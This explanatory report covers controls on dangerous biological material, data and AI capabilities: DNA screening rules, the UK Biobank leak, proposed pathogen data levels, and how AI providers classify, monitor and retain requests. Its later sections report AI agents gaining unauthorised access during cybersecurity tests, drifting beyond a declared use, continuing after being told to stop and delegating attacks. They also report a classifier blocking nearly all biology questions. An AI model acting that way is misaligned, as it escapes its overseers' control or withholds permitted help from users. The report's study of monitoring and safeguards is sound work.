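For most of this period, American providers could choose whether to screen. A 2024 federal framework was meant to change that through research funding. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), it required providers to declare that they followed it, screen orders and customers, report suspicious orders, keep records and protect their data. In May 2025, an executive order called for a replacement within 90 days, and implementation stalled. *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening*, written during this gap, reported that no country had enacted a law requiring providers to screen.

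The replacement arrived on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, explains the new rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The software will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

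The 2024 framework relied largely on companies' own declarations. The main advance is that NIST will send suppliers test orders, as the MIT researchers did. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that verified software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

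The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but it doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that serves only those customers has little reason to pay for screening. According to comments by Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), the rules for machines apply only to new ones, and many older ones are already in laboratories. Manufacturers are encouraged, but not required, to buy them back. NIST also has a lot to do in little time, without assured funding.

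Only Congress can extend the screening requirement to everyone. In June 2026, scientists, technologists and former White House officials used GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) to call for mandatory screening, and major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole market. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a Senate bill from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would cover every provider selling to US customers and require audits and adversarial tests. A House bill, H.R. 10197, went to committee on August 31, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will need to be reintroduced.

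A national law would not cover foreign providers that sell to foreign customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that access to the American market could give companies elsewhere an economic reason to adopt screening, and notes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

Better coverage matters because an attacker needs only one lenient provider. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. It wants more than 80% of providers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. It also wants enough secrecy that a malicious customer can't easily tell which providers might let an order through. That complicates public scrutiny, because publishing each company's test results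 would help attackers find lenient providers as well as helping buyers find trustworthy ones. NIST could publish overall failure rates and name the companies that failed only to regulators.

### Person, item and purpose

All three controls examine the item more systematically than the purpose, and they differ in how closely they look at the person.

| Control | Person | Item | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
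| Select Agent Program | FBI check of every user | Published list of agents | Employer judges need; government approves a few restricted experiments |
| July 2026 research policy | No general vetting; bars some foreign partners | Likely results of the experiment | Reviewers weigh risks and benefits if the project might be dangerous |
| DNA order screening | Provider verifies the customer | Match with sequences of concern | Mostly inferred from the customer's institution and work |

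The imbalance exists because a gatekeeper can check a microbe against a list, or a sequence against a database, and get the same answer every time, while assessing an applicant's purpose takes judgement. Gatekeepers usually rely on evidence of the applicant's job instead. Requiring that evidence would have stopped Harris, whose laboratory didn't exist, but it offers little protection against someone who misuses a real research job, as the FBI concluded Ivins did.

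The three controls also differ in what a gatekeeper can do after a mistake. Inspectors can close a laboratory and secure its samples, and a DNA company can at least tell the FBI where it sent an order. Nobody could have recalled the bird flu papers after journals published them. An AI model's answer is also information, so a provider that approves the wrong request can't recall the answer either, although unlike the journals, it knows who received it.

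You's proposal for improving the purpose check is to involve people who understand logistics and customer-vendor relationships. They may know what a normal order from a particular kind of business looks like, and therefore when to question an order that would not be flagged by checking a list of sequences or a criminal record.

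## Does approval for a stated purpose work for biological data and AI tools?

For almost twenty years, geneticists who want data about individual volunteers have had to state a purpose and get it approved. The rules exist mainly to protect the volunteers' privacy. In early 2026, two groups of researchers proposed similar rules to prevent misuse of data on dangerous viruses and of AI tools that make biological predictions or designs.

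### Applying for genetic data

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs a large archive of genetic and health data called dbGaP. Anyone can see summaries of the studies in it, but scientists who want records of individual people have to apply for particular datasets. A senior investigator names the colleagues who will use the data and describes the planned research, and an official at the investigator's institution co-signs the application.

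An NIH committee then compares the plan with what the volunteers agreed to. People who gave blood for a diabetes study may have consented only to research on diabetes. In that case, the committee should approve a search for genes that affect insulin and refuse a study of the genetics of school grades. Investigators must report on their work each year to renew their approval, and NIH can suspend anyone who breaks the terms.

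Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that the committees can take months to check a plan against a consent form. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or meant to block unpopular lines of research, and appeals are difficult or impossible.

Some approved users have broken the terms. In 2009, Yale researchers retracted a paper on addiction because they had published it before an embargo on the data ended. In 2022, Cleveland State University fired a tenured professor who had used dbGaP data in work on race and intelligence that NIH concluded went beyond the approved use. Both cases came to light because the researchers published their work, and someone who uses the data privately for a forbidden purpose leaves no such evidence.

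In 2025, NIH raised its security standard for storing the data and stopped giving access to institutions in six countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A cancer researcher in Shanghai now can't get the data for any purpose, so this part of the scheme gates access by identity.

UK Biobank, a British charity that holds health data and DNA sequences from 500,000 volunteers, has been more open to researchers abroad. Its volunteers agreed to any health-related research in the public interest, by scientists anywhere in the world. UK Biobank (2026) explained how access works in an oversight report published in June. Staff check that an institution has a record of health research and isn't in a country under sanctions, and they run background checks on each researcher. The application describes the project and the data it needs. The institution then signs a contract, normally for three years,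 that forbids passing the data on. Researchers report every year, and staff compare their publications with the approved plan. The report doesn't say how many applications UK Biobank refuses or how long it takes to decide.

These approvals used to be more specific. When UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012, it released particular datasets to answer a question fixed in advance. From about 2016 it also gave data to exploratory projects that weren't tied to one question. In the language of warrants, UK Biobank gave up some particularity for a scientific reason. Someone searching the whole genome for causes of a disease can't say beforehand which genes will matter. But it is harder to show that a user has departed from a declared use when that use is vague.

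### Volunteers' data for sale

On April 14, 2026, an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to say that somebody was offering its data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Staff looked through more than 160 listings and found three that appeared to offer records of individual participants, including one advertised as covering all 500,000. The records contained no names or addresses. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, although its account relies heavily on what the institutions involved have told it.

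UK Biobank traced the data to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. According to the lead researchers, a postgraduate at one hospital and a temporary employee at another had used the accounts of registered colleagues. UK Biobank hadn't established the source of the remaining listing by June. In the two cases with an explanation, the approved research seems to have been genuine, so tougher questions about its purpose probably wouldn't have helped.

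Better control of downloads would have kept participants' data on the platform. Since 2024, UK Biobank has made most researchers analyse its data on its own online platform and blocked them from downloading the files. But they could still download their results, and nobody checked what the results contained, so a user could alter a table of participants, save it as a result and download it. The campaign group medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) had pointed out the apparent lack of output checks in March, a month before the email.

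UK Biobank also paid a company to monitor the internet and the dark web for its data, but the company missed the listings. The independent expert who advised on the report thought UK Biobank might never have found them without the tip-off. If so, it could easily have missed earlier sales.

Older copies of the data are even harder to control. Until 2024, researchers normally downloaded the data to their own computers and promised to delete it when their project ended. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download it, and about 700 have failed to confirm that they deleted it. Some researchers have also accidentally exposed records when they published their code. The Next Web reports that an investigation in March 2026 found dozens of such leaks on the code-sharing website GitHub.

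UK Biobank banned the hospitals and, on April 23, closed the platform to everyone. It emailed 28,582 researchers about the closure, and some reported that they would miss thesis or grant deadlines. UK Biobank first expected to reopen the platform in early May. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reports that by October 22 an outside security firm had approved the platform and UK Biobank was waiting for government permission. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for an event on December 16, describes a staged reopening. Because a few users were dishonest, thousands of others lost access for at least six months.

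*UKB-RAP*, a notice from UK Biobank's chief executive (Collins, 2026), sets out stricter new rules. Only institutions that are up to date with training, annual reports and deletion will regain access. They won't be able to download results at first. Staff will then check a limited number by hand, and UK Biobank hopes to have an automated system by early 2027. It estimates that checking everything by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff.

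Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the incident to argue that review before access isn't enough, and that institutions should be accountable for what happens to the data afterwards. In July, Britain's Department of Health and Social Care published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), which sets out how it expects organisations to give approved users access.

### Would this record be good enough for pathogens?

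A breach of privacy is serious, but the harm from this one seems limited so far. UK Biobank knows of no one who has identified a participant without that participant's cooperation. Of the roughly 425,000 volunteers it could contact, 158 had withdrawn by May 22. By contrast, leaked data on how to make a virus spread more easily could contribute to a pandemic.

The approval rule shows roughly how much this difference matters. By mid-2024, UK Biobank had supplied downloads to more than 4,000 projects. If 3 in every 4,000 approvals lead to a harmful leak, q is 750 in a million, and approval is worthwhile as long as a leak does less than about 1,330 times as much harm as a typical project does good. That is plausible for health records without names. For data on a pandemic virus, the harm H might be 100,000 times the benefit B, and q would have to be below about 10 in a million. A gate with UK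 Biobank's record would need to cut its leak rate by a factor of 75, and probably more, because UK Biobank discovered the three listings only after a tip-off and may have missed other leaks.

### Five levels for pathogen data

In *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, 2026), Bloomfield, Black and colleagues propose restricting some of the data that AI models learn from. Their companion paper on dual-use pathogen data gives the details.

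Some argue that a model's dangerous abilities depend on its training data. The developers of two large biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left out certain viral data, and the models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. When researchers later trained Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Leaving data out can therefore weaken a model, but anyone who has the data may be able to reverse the effect.

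The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), and the controls build up from one level to the next.

| Level | Data covered | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None, or optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs of use and stated intent, and limits on download volume |
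| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive in the environment or evade detection | Accredited identity, hardware keys, hidden marks that help trace leaks |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that are likely to infect humans more transmissible, more harmful, or resistant to immunity or treatment | Approval of the use, and work inside a secure platform |
| BDL-4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading immunity than known natural strains | Pre-screening, and a secure platform with extra checks such as facial recognition |

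BDL-2 is mainly identity gating, and use gating begins at BDL-3. On the secure platforms, scientists would send their code to the data instead of downloading the data, and anything they took away would have to pass a check first. UK Biobank's platform lacked this check. Checking could be harder in biosecurity, because a checker would have to recognise a dangerous genetic sequence, not just a table of patients. Scientists also couldn't take away the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of a model trained on highly hazardous data. UK Biobank is similarly concerned that people could prompt a model trained on its records to reproduce them.

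Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to set up an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Researchers could appeal to an independent body, and this would address the main complaints about NIH's committees. Unlike most American controls on pathogen research and DNA orders, the rules would also cover privately funded laboratories.

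The levels assume that functional data, meaning measurements of what a genetic change does to a virus, is more dangerous than the sequence alone. Researchers haven't fully tested this assumption, and Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. If those predictions become good enough, the strictest controls would apply to the wrong data, and the levels would need revision.

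### Managed access to AI tools

In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for NTI, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose controlling access to the tools themselves. How much vetting a user needs depends partly on how they get the tool. Someone who downloads the full model can remove its safeguards and pass it on. Someone who uses it through an API, which sends requests to a model on the provider's computers, normally can't do either, and the provider can watch for unusual requests. The framework therefore requires less vetting for API users.

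| Risk of the tool | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
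| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Legitimate users with a reason |

Developers would assess a tool's risk by considering how someone could misuse it. They would rate it riskier if it learned from new experimental data, produced designs unlike anything in nature, or worked across many organisms.

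A developer might identify a user by checking an email address and an institutional affiliation. If access requires a reason, users would also show identification or take a video call, and provide evidence that they are scientists, such as publications. For a specific project, the developer could ask for grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans.

This last tier is use gating, but it doesn't really test necessity, because the checks establish that a project exists without establishing that a safer tool would fail. DNA companies check high-risk orders more strictly, often requiring a biosafety officer's signed approval. Carter and Butchello justify the difference by pointing out that an AI tool provides only a design, not the material to build it.

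They also interviewed people at six organisations that had tried or considered managed access. One US national laboratory has a detailed model of how epidemics would spread across the country, and runs it only for federal agencies. An agency describes a scenario, and the laboratory's staff run the model and explain the results. This gives the laboratory tight control, but the computing required causes delays, and few journals will publish results from a closed model.

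Another national laboratory shares its design tools with vetted partners, but lets outsiders use its combined AI and experimental systems only in person and under supervision. A small foundation shares datasets mostly with researchers it already knows, mainly so that the people who made the data can publish first. The other three organisations were still working out their rules: a small group with a tool that disguises dangerous sequences to test DNA screening, an international vaccine collaboration, and a funder that also develops biological models.

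The smaller organisations struggled with legal fees and staff time, while the national laboratories already had the computers, lawyers and vetting procedures. Several of the six had judged the risks of their tools case by case, with little guidance. The interviews are useful evidence about costs, but they include no count of refused applicants or discovered misuse.

### Objections and replies

In the blog post *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees doubts that university laboratories will cooperate. These committees took years to start rewarding scientists for releasing open software, and most still wouldn't count a restricted release as a comparable achievement. The laboratory would also have to pay to keep the service running.

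Both proposals address the cost. Carter and Butchello want funders to provide free or cheap computing for developers who follow the rules. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a secure platform, with user fees covering its operation. Neither measure does much about academic promotion unless journals and universities also start giving credit for restricted releases.

Researchers in poorer countries could lose out in another way. Experts who contributed to Carter and Butchello's study warned that the usual signs of legitimacy favour well-known, well-funded institutions. A scientist at a new institute there may have a good reason to use a tool but few publications and no large grant. Carter and Butchello reply that an API can widen access, because users don't need powerful computers or much technical skill, and that developers should be flexible about what evidence of legitimacy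 they accept. But flexibility helps impostors, who can offer a reasonable explanation instead of documents. Foreign scientists might also avoid a platform run by the US government, and NIH's ban on six countries shows how suddenly a government can end access.

Controls also can't do much about high-risk data that scientists have already published, because nobody can recall them from the open web (Axios, *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026). So Bloomfield and colleagues would regulate only new data. They expect such controls to matter because pathogen data are expensive and take expertise to produce, while AI is becoming widely available. The value of their scheme therefore depends on how much future models will need data that don't yet exist.

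Restricting access to data could slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), from the same blog, considers how the data levels would have worked early in the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak, but somebody would have to decide very quickly. Scientists published the COVID-19 virus's genome on January 11, 2020, and vaccine developers started work within days. The World Health Organization didn't declare an international emergency until January 30, so an exemption that depended on its declaration would have come almost three weeks late.

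### What is already in use

Several developers already offer tiered access, though often partly for commercial reasons. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts protein structures. Anyone can use it through an online service, but only academic and other non-commercial users can download its weights. EvolutionaryScale provides ESM3 through an API and has released a smaller version openly to academics. GISAID, a database of virus genomes, requires users to have an institutional email address and agree to its terms. CEPI, which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, has committed to building a shared platform for its AI tools.

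The Biosecurity Data Levels are still a proposal. More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on hazardous data in principle, but Congress hasn't created the board that would write the rules. In May, *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) proposed a separate managed access framework for American biological data. The federal research policy of July 2026 mostly exempts purely computational work, so American scientists can generally decide for themselves whether to publish a high-risk model.

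## How can an AI provider check what a request is for?

Developers of biological AI tools can ask less of API users than of people who download a tool, because API use happens on the provider's own computers. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave its name to this kind of arrangement, which lets people use an AI system through a controlled service without giving them the system itself.

Shevlane notes that a model is both information and a tool. Anyone who has the file can copy and study it, and can run it with a suitable computer. If a developer controls only the information, users end up with either too little to use the model at all or enough to use it for anything. For example, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. People couldn't use it unless they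 found substitute code online, and then they could use it however they liked. A developer also can't take back a file once people have it.

With a hosted model, the developer can restrict what users ask, watch what they do, close accounts and withdraw an ability that proves harmful. Some of these controls are built into the software and others into the procedure for getting access. A developer who doesn't want a language model to diagnose patients could leave medical texts out of its training data, or vet customers and turn away those who want diagnoses.

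Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only to approved users, who needed further approval to build an application on it. Providers have since moved much of the checking from the application to the individual request, as with Claude Fable's classifiers, so knowing what each request is for has become more important.

### One request through the layers

The hospital's security team wants a working exploit for its patient-records server. The provider starts by checking who is applying. According to Wybitul, existing services can verify identity documents or researchers' records for a one-off cost of less than $2 per person. This gives the provider someone to hold responsible and may deter some criminals, but it doesn't show who is using the account. Two of the UK Biobank leaks came from people using colleagues' accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards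 with our customers* reports that some misuse of AI models has involved stolen business logins.

The hospital's management can then confirm that the team's members work there and have permission to run the test. Management knows things that a provider would struggle to find out, and the hospital could lose its access if management is wrong. OpenAI relies on this incentive when it exempts business customers from its usual monitoring logs but makes them responsible for their users' compliance with its policies. But an employer can misjudge its staff, as the Army did if the FBI was right about Bruce Ivins.

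Next, the requester declares the use by giving the server's address, the dates, and the reason a scan isn't enough. These statements prove very little until somebody checks them, but they still give the provider something to compare later requests with.

When the team asks for the exploit, a safeguard classifier reads the request and the answer. It can recognise an exploit, but it can't determine who owns the server. If the classifier flags an approved team's request, the provider's system should therefore compare the request with the declared use instead of automatically refusing it. Software could do this fairly easily for the hospital by looking for the server's address on a list. The comparison would be much harder if a customer had declared "cancer research" as its use.

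If a request doesn't match what the customer declared, the provider has a reason to ask questions. A match shows only that the customer is consistent, so an impostor who declared the hospital's server at the start would pass every time. The comparison is still useful because approved testers write exploits as part of their normal work, and a change of target may be the only visible sign that something is wrong.

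The provider's log records what the team asked and what the model answered, but not what the team did with the exploit. To find that out, a reviewer would need the hospital's own test report or system records. If the review goes badly, the provider can stop further requests by revoking access.

### Matching credentials to content

Wybitul's 2025 paper on access controls describes how a provider could connect the classifier to the user's credentials. Experts would help the provider divide sensitive knowledge into categories and choose a credential for each. In its pathogen biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.

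Existing rules mostly classify whole organisms or chemicals, so the experts would have to break the work on a pathogen into parts, such as obtaining it, growing it and purifying it, and estimate how often each part serves a harmful purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives some reason to think this can be done, since it lists the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons. But Wybitul concedes that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of parts that honest researchers need.

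The system would classify the model's answer while the model was writing it. If the answer clearly belonged to a category that required a credential the user lacked, the system would refuse and name that credential. If the classification was doubtful, the system could let the model finish and have the answer reviewed before the user saw it.

Wybitul considers three ways to classify requests. A provider could train a separate model for each level of access. This would be very secure because the models for lower levels would lack the restricted knowledge, but it might require dozens of models. The provider could also use outside classifiers, as providers do now. These are quick to introduce, but they have to be fast, so they are sometimes less capable than the model they monitor and may misjudge its answers. Wybitul proposes a third way, which is to put each restricted subject in a small module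 inside a single model.

The modules would depend on a training method called gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text and measuring its error. The gradient gives the effect that a small change in each parameter would have on that error, and training normally adjusts all the parameters to reduce it. Gradient routing blocks some of the adjustments, depending on the text. In a simple version, training on a text x changes parameter θⱼ as follows:

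θⱼ ← θⱼ − η · mⱼ(x) · ∂L/∂θⱼ

Here L is the error, η sets the size of the step, and mⱼ(x) is a mask, equal to 1 if the text may change that parameter and 0 if it may not. For a paper on virology, the mask is 1 inside the virology module and 0 everywhere else, so the knowledge the model gains from the paper should end up in that module. Switching the module off should then remove that knowledge.

The method can work even when the labels on the training texts are incomplete. Cloud and colleagues trained a model so that what it learned from predicting the word "California" went into a single position in its internal state. That position also became associated with Oregon, Sacramento and other related words, although the researchers had routed only "California". Once part of a network specialises in a subject, it seems to learn related material too.

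In Wybitul's design, the model would activate a virology module whenever it needed that knowledge. Software outside the model would detect the activation, check the user's credentials, and block the answer if the user lacked them. It would be hard to get the knowledge without triggering this check, because the model couldn't give the restricted answer with the module off. Wybitul calls the whole framework a high-level proposal and the module idea entirely theoretical.

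### What researchers have tested since

Two later experiments tested whether training can separate knowledge in this way. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and confined its knowledge of biology to a removable part. At any given level of general knowledge, the model knew less biology after the removal than models trained without the biology articles. A plausible reason is that articles on other subjects also contain some biology. The method needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

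The removal was also fairly durable. The researchers had to retrain the model on 92 million tokens of biology text to restore its biology knowledge to normal, compared with 13 million after a standard method that suppresses knowledge once training is over.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a system that a provider could use. Its main model had 800 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. A single training run produced about the same results as five separately trained models, using a fifth of the computing. A provider could switch each of the four modules on or off, which allows 16 combinations.

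The researchers measured how much of a removed subject a model retained by finding what share of an ordinary model's training would give the same performance on it. When only half the training texts had labels, the figure was 60% with the modules off, compared with 85% for models trained without the labelled texts. Switching off the modules therefore worked better than leaving out the labelled texts, but much of the performance remained. The researchers suspect that general knowledge of language accounts for much of the remainder in small models. With complete labels, performance on the removed subjects fell further behind that of ordinary models as the researchers increased model size to 5 billion parameters.

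Frontier models are much larger than this, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They measured how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could help with a dangerous task. Some subjects may also overlap too much for any method to separate them cleanly.

Neither experiment tested Wybitul's alarm. In the 2026 design, the provider decides in advance which modules to switch on for a customer. That would make identity gating harder to get round, since a customer without the cybersecurity module would lack much of the capability rather than just being refused. But the design wouldn't help the provider tell whether an approved customer wanted an exploit for the hospital's server or the insurer's.

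### When honest and harmful work look the same

A classifier could interpret a request correctly and still fail to identify its purpose, because legitimate and harmful work may differ only in what people do with the result. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. Similarly, people who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against.

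A provider can learn more from a series of requests than from a single one, provided that honest and harmful projects differ in some of the requests they involve. Suppose 1 user in 10,000 has a harmful plan, and one kind of request is 1.5 times as common in harmful projects as in honest ones. One such request hardly changes the odds that a user has a harmful plan. Twenty of them multiply the odds by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, which raises the chance of a harmful plan to roughly one in four.

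These numbers are invented, and the calculation overstates how much the provider would learn, because it treats each request as independent evidence when the requests in a real project tend to resemble one another. Even so, three out of four users flagged at that point would be innocent. If the two kinds of project involved exactly the same requests, the ratio would be 1 and no number of requests would change the odds. The provider would then need evidence from outside the conversation, such as a phone call to the hospital.

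The requests may also be spread across sessions and accounts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) warns that harmful intent often becomes clear only when several interactions are viewed together, and that people can coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research.

### Blocking now or investigating later

A real-time classifier can stop an answer before it reaches the user, but it has to decide quickly and with limited context. Providers compensate with a safety margin, so the classifier also blocks requests that are probably harmless but close to harmful ones. When Anthropic launched Fable, it blocked almost all biology questions so that it could release the model for other work.

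By August, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. People asking about their symptoms or lab results then had far fewer problems. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, so by Anthropic's account Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

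Margins don't necessarily narrow as classifiers improve, because the models improve too. Anthropic chose a wider margin for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1 because that model was better at hacking, though the company still expected fewer false alarms than when the first Fable launched.

Analyzing requests after the fact gives the provider more context and interrupts fewer people. A false alarm wastes some of an investigator's time, but the user may never notice unless the provider suspends the account while investigating. The drawback is that the provider catches misuse later. If it takes a day to connect twenty suspicious requests, an impostor at the hospital has had the exploit for a day.

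Whether a provider should block answers immediately or analyze requests later should depend on how much harm a single answer can do. If one answer could be enough to cause a catastrophe, the provider has to block it in time and accept more false refusals. If the harm takes weeks of further work, later analysis could interrupt the project without disrupting honest users. Wybitul's idea of holding doubtful answers for review falls between these options. The delay would be easier to accept for a drug company planning next month's experiments than for a hospital in the middle of a cyberattack.

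The two methods can also support each other. Anthropic doubts it can stop every attempt to get around its classifiers, so it aims to make success slow and expensive enough that the company can detect misuse before it spreads.

### Who keeps the conversations?

Someone has to store conversations to analyse a pattern over several weeks. Many businesses had negotiated zero data retention, under which a provider discards their prompts after processing them. Banks, law firms and drug companies often work under rules about who may see a document, and an AI company's safety reviewer may not qualify. Even under zero data retention, Anthropic kept the results from its safety classifiers.

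Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Mythos-class models took effect on June 9, 2026, and applied even to customers with zero-retention contracts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that its staff can't read the conversations by default. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Customers therefore had to rely on Anthropic's internal controls, much as Americans whose messages the FBI holds have to rely on the FBI's internal controls.

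OpenAI responded on August 19 with a preview of Private Safety Processing. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) said the preview gave OpenAI an immediate way to compete with Anthropic. Anthropic then announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a public beta opened in November. Both systems let customers keep conversations on storage they control, while automated systems search those conversations for patterns of misuse.

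| Arrangement | Who holds the conversations | Who receives an alert | Can the provider's staff read flagged content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic or its cloud partner | Anthropic | Yes, a small approved group |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | The customer | No |
| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The customer; OpenAI sees only the type and severity | Only if the customer shares it |
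| OpenAI's Safety Retention, for particular customers | OpenAI | OpenAI | Yes |

Anthropic's alerts contain no prompts or answers, so the customer's security team has to investigate them using its own records. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the team also has to find the staff for this work.

Sending alerts to the customer makes sense if a thief has stolen a hospital employee's login, because the hospital wants to catch the thief and knows what its staff normally do. It works poorly if the customer itself is misusing the model, since the alerts then go to the people they are about. When customers hold the records, a provider also loses part of its advantage over the FBI's auditors, who depend on the bureau for logs. Publishing figures on misuse could become harder too, because Anthropic would need customers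 to report which alerts were real.

OpenAI keeps more power to act because it learns what type of activity its system has detected and can decide whether to enforce its rules. But its staff would make that decision without reading the conversation. A customer who disagrees can appeal and may choose to share supporting information. A hospital whose logs contain patient records might then have to choose between its patients' privacy and its access to the model.

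For severe risks, OpenAI reserves the right to end zero retention for a particular customer's use of particular models, after written notice, and to let staff read content that its classifiers flag. This is somewhat like a warrant, since it applies to a named customer and requires a reason, but the company that wants to read the messages also decides whether the reason is good enough.

Customers still have to trust that the automated systems do only what the provider promises. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, proposes replacing some of that trust with technical guarantees, such as remote attestation, which lets a customer verify what software a distant computer is running. Appeals, incidents and software updates remain difficult because each may require someone to look at data or change a system that the guarantees are supposed to keep closed.

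### Requests from AI agents

An identity check and a declared use both describe a person or an organisation, but an AI agent may write the requests. Suppose the hospital's team tells an agent to test the records server overnight. The agent might send hundreds of requests and pass some of the work to other agents. The requests all come from an approved account, but nobody on the team has read them. If the agent finds a connection from the server to the insurer's network and starts looking for flaws there, it has gone beyond the declared use, even though nobody at the hospital lied or changed their mind.

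Agents sometimes exceed their authority, and checking the user's honesty more thoroughly wouldn't prevent this. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Pogorelec, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards should help to identify such behaviour as well as deliberate misuse. OpenAI similarly wants its monitoring to detect an agent that carries on after the user has told it to stop.

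Delegation also makes deliberate misuse harder to trace. Pogorelec describes an operation that Anthropic documented in September, in which one AI agent handed attack tasks to others and roughly 50 organisations were targeted. An agent that receives a task from another may have no reliable information about who started the work or why. The provider may also lack this information unless the original declaration accompanies the task.

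Computer security has an older principle for such cases, called least privilege, under which a user or program should have only the permissions its task requires. Roland and colleagues cite it in support of access control. The hospital's agent could have permission for the records server alone, and could give its helpers no more than that. To add another machine, it would have to ask a member of the team, and at midnight it might have to wait until morning for an answer.

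## How do access programmes for AI hacking capabilities work, and have they held?

A provider that can't tell what a request is for can still decide which defenders should get a capability first. Differential access means distributing AI hacking capabilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. Anthropic and OpenAI have both built such programmes since early 2026. Outsiders know much more about how well the safeguards work against ordinary users than about how well the companies vet the people they approve.

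### Why favour defenders?

Supporters of differential access argue that if providers refuse all hacking requests, attackers may end up with better tools than the people they attack. An attacker can use an open-weight model slightly behind the best ones, steal a better model, or, with a government's resources, train one. A hospital that relies on commercial models has none of these options. Supporters also complain that developers usually ask how somebody could misuse a capability but seldom ask which defenders could use it safely.

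Under differential access, a developer promotes low-risk capabilities by publishing them or paying defenders to adopt them. It manages access to riskier ones by checking customers' identities and monitoring what they do. It withholds the most dangerous capabilities, comparable to those of state hackers, from all but a few defenders.

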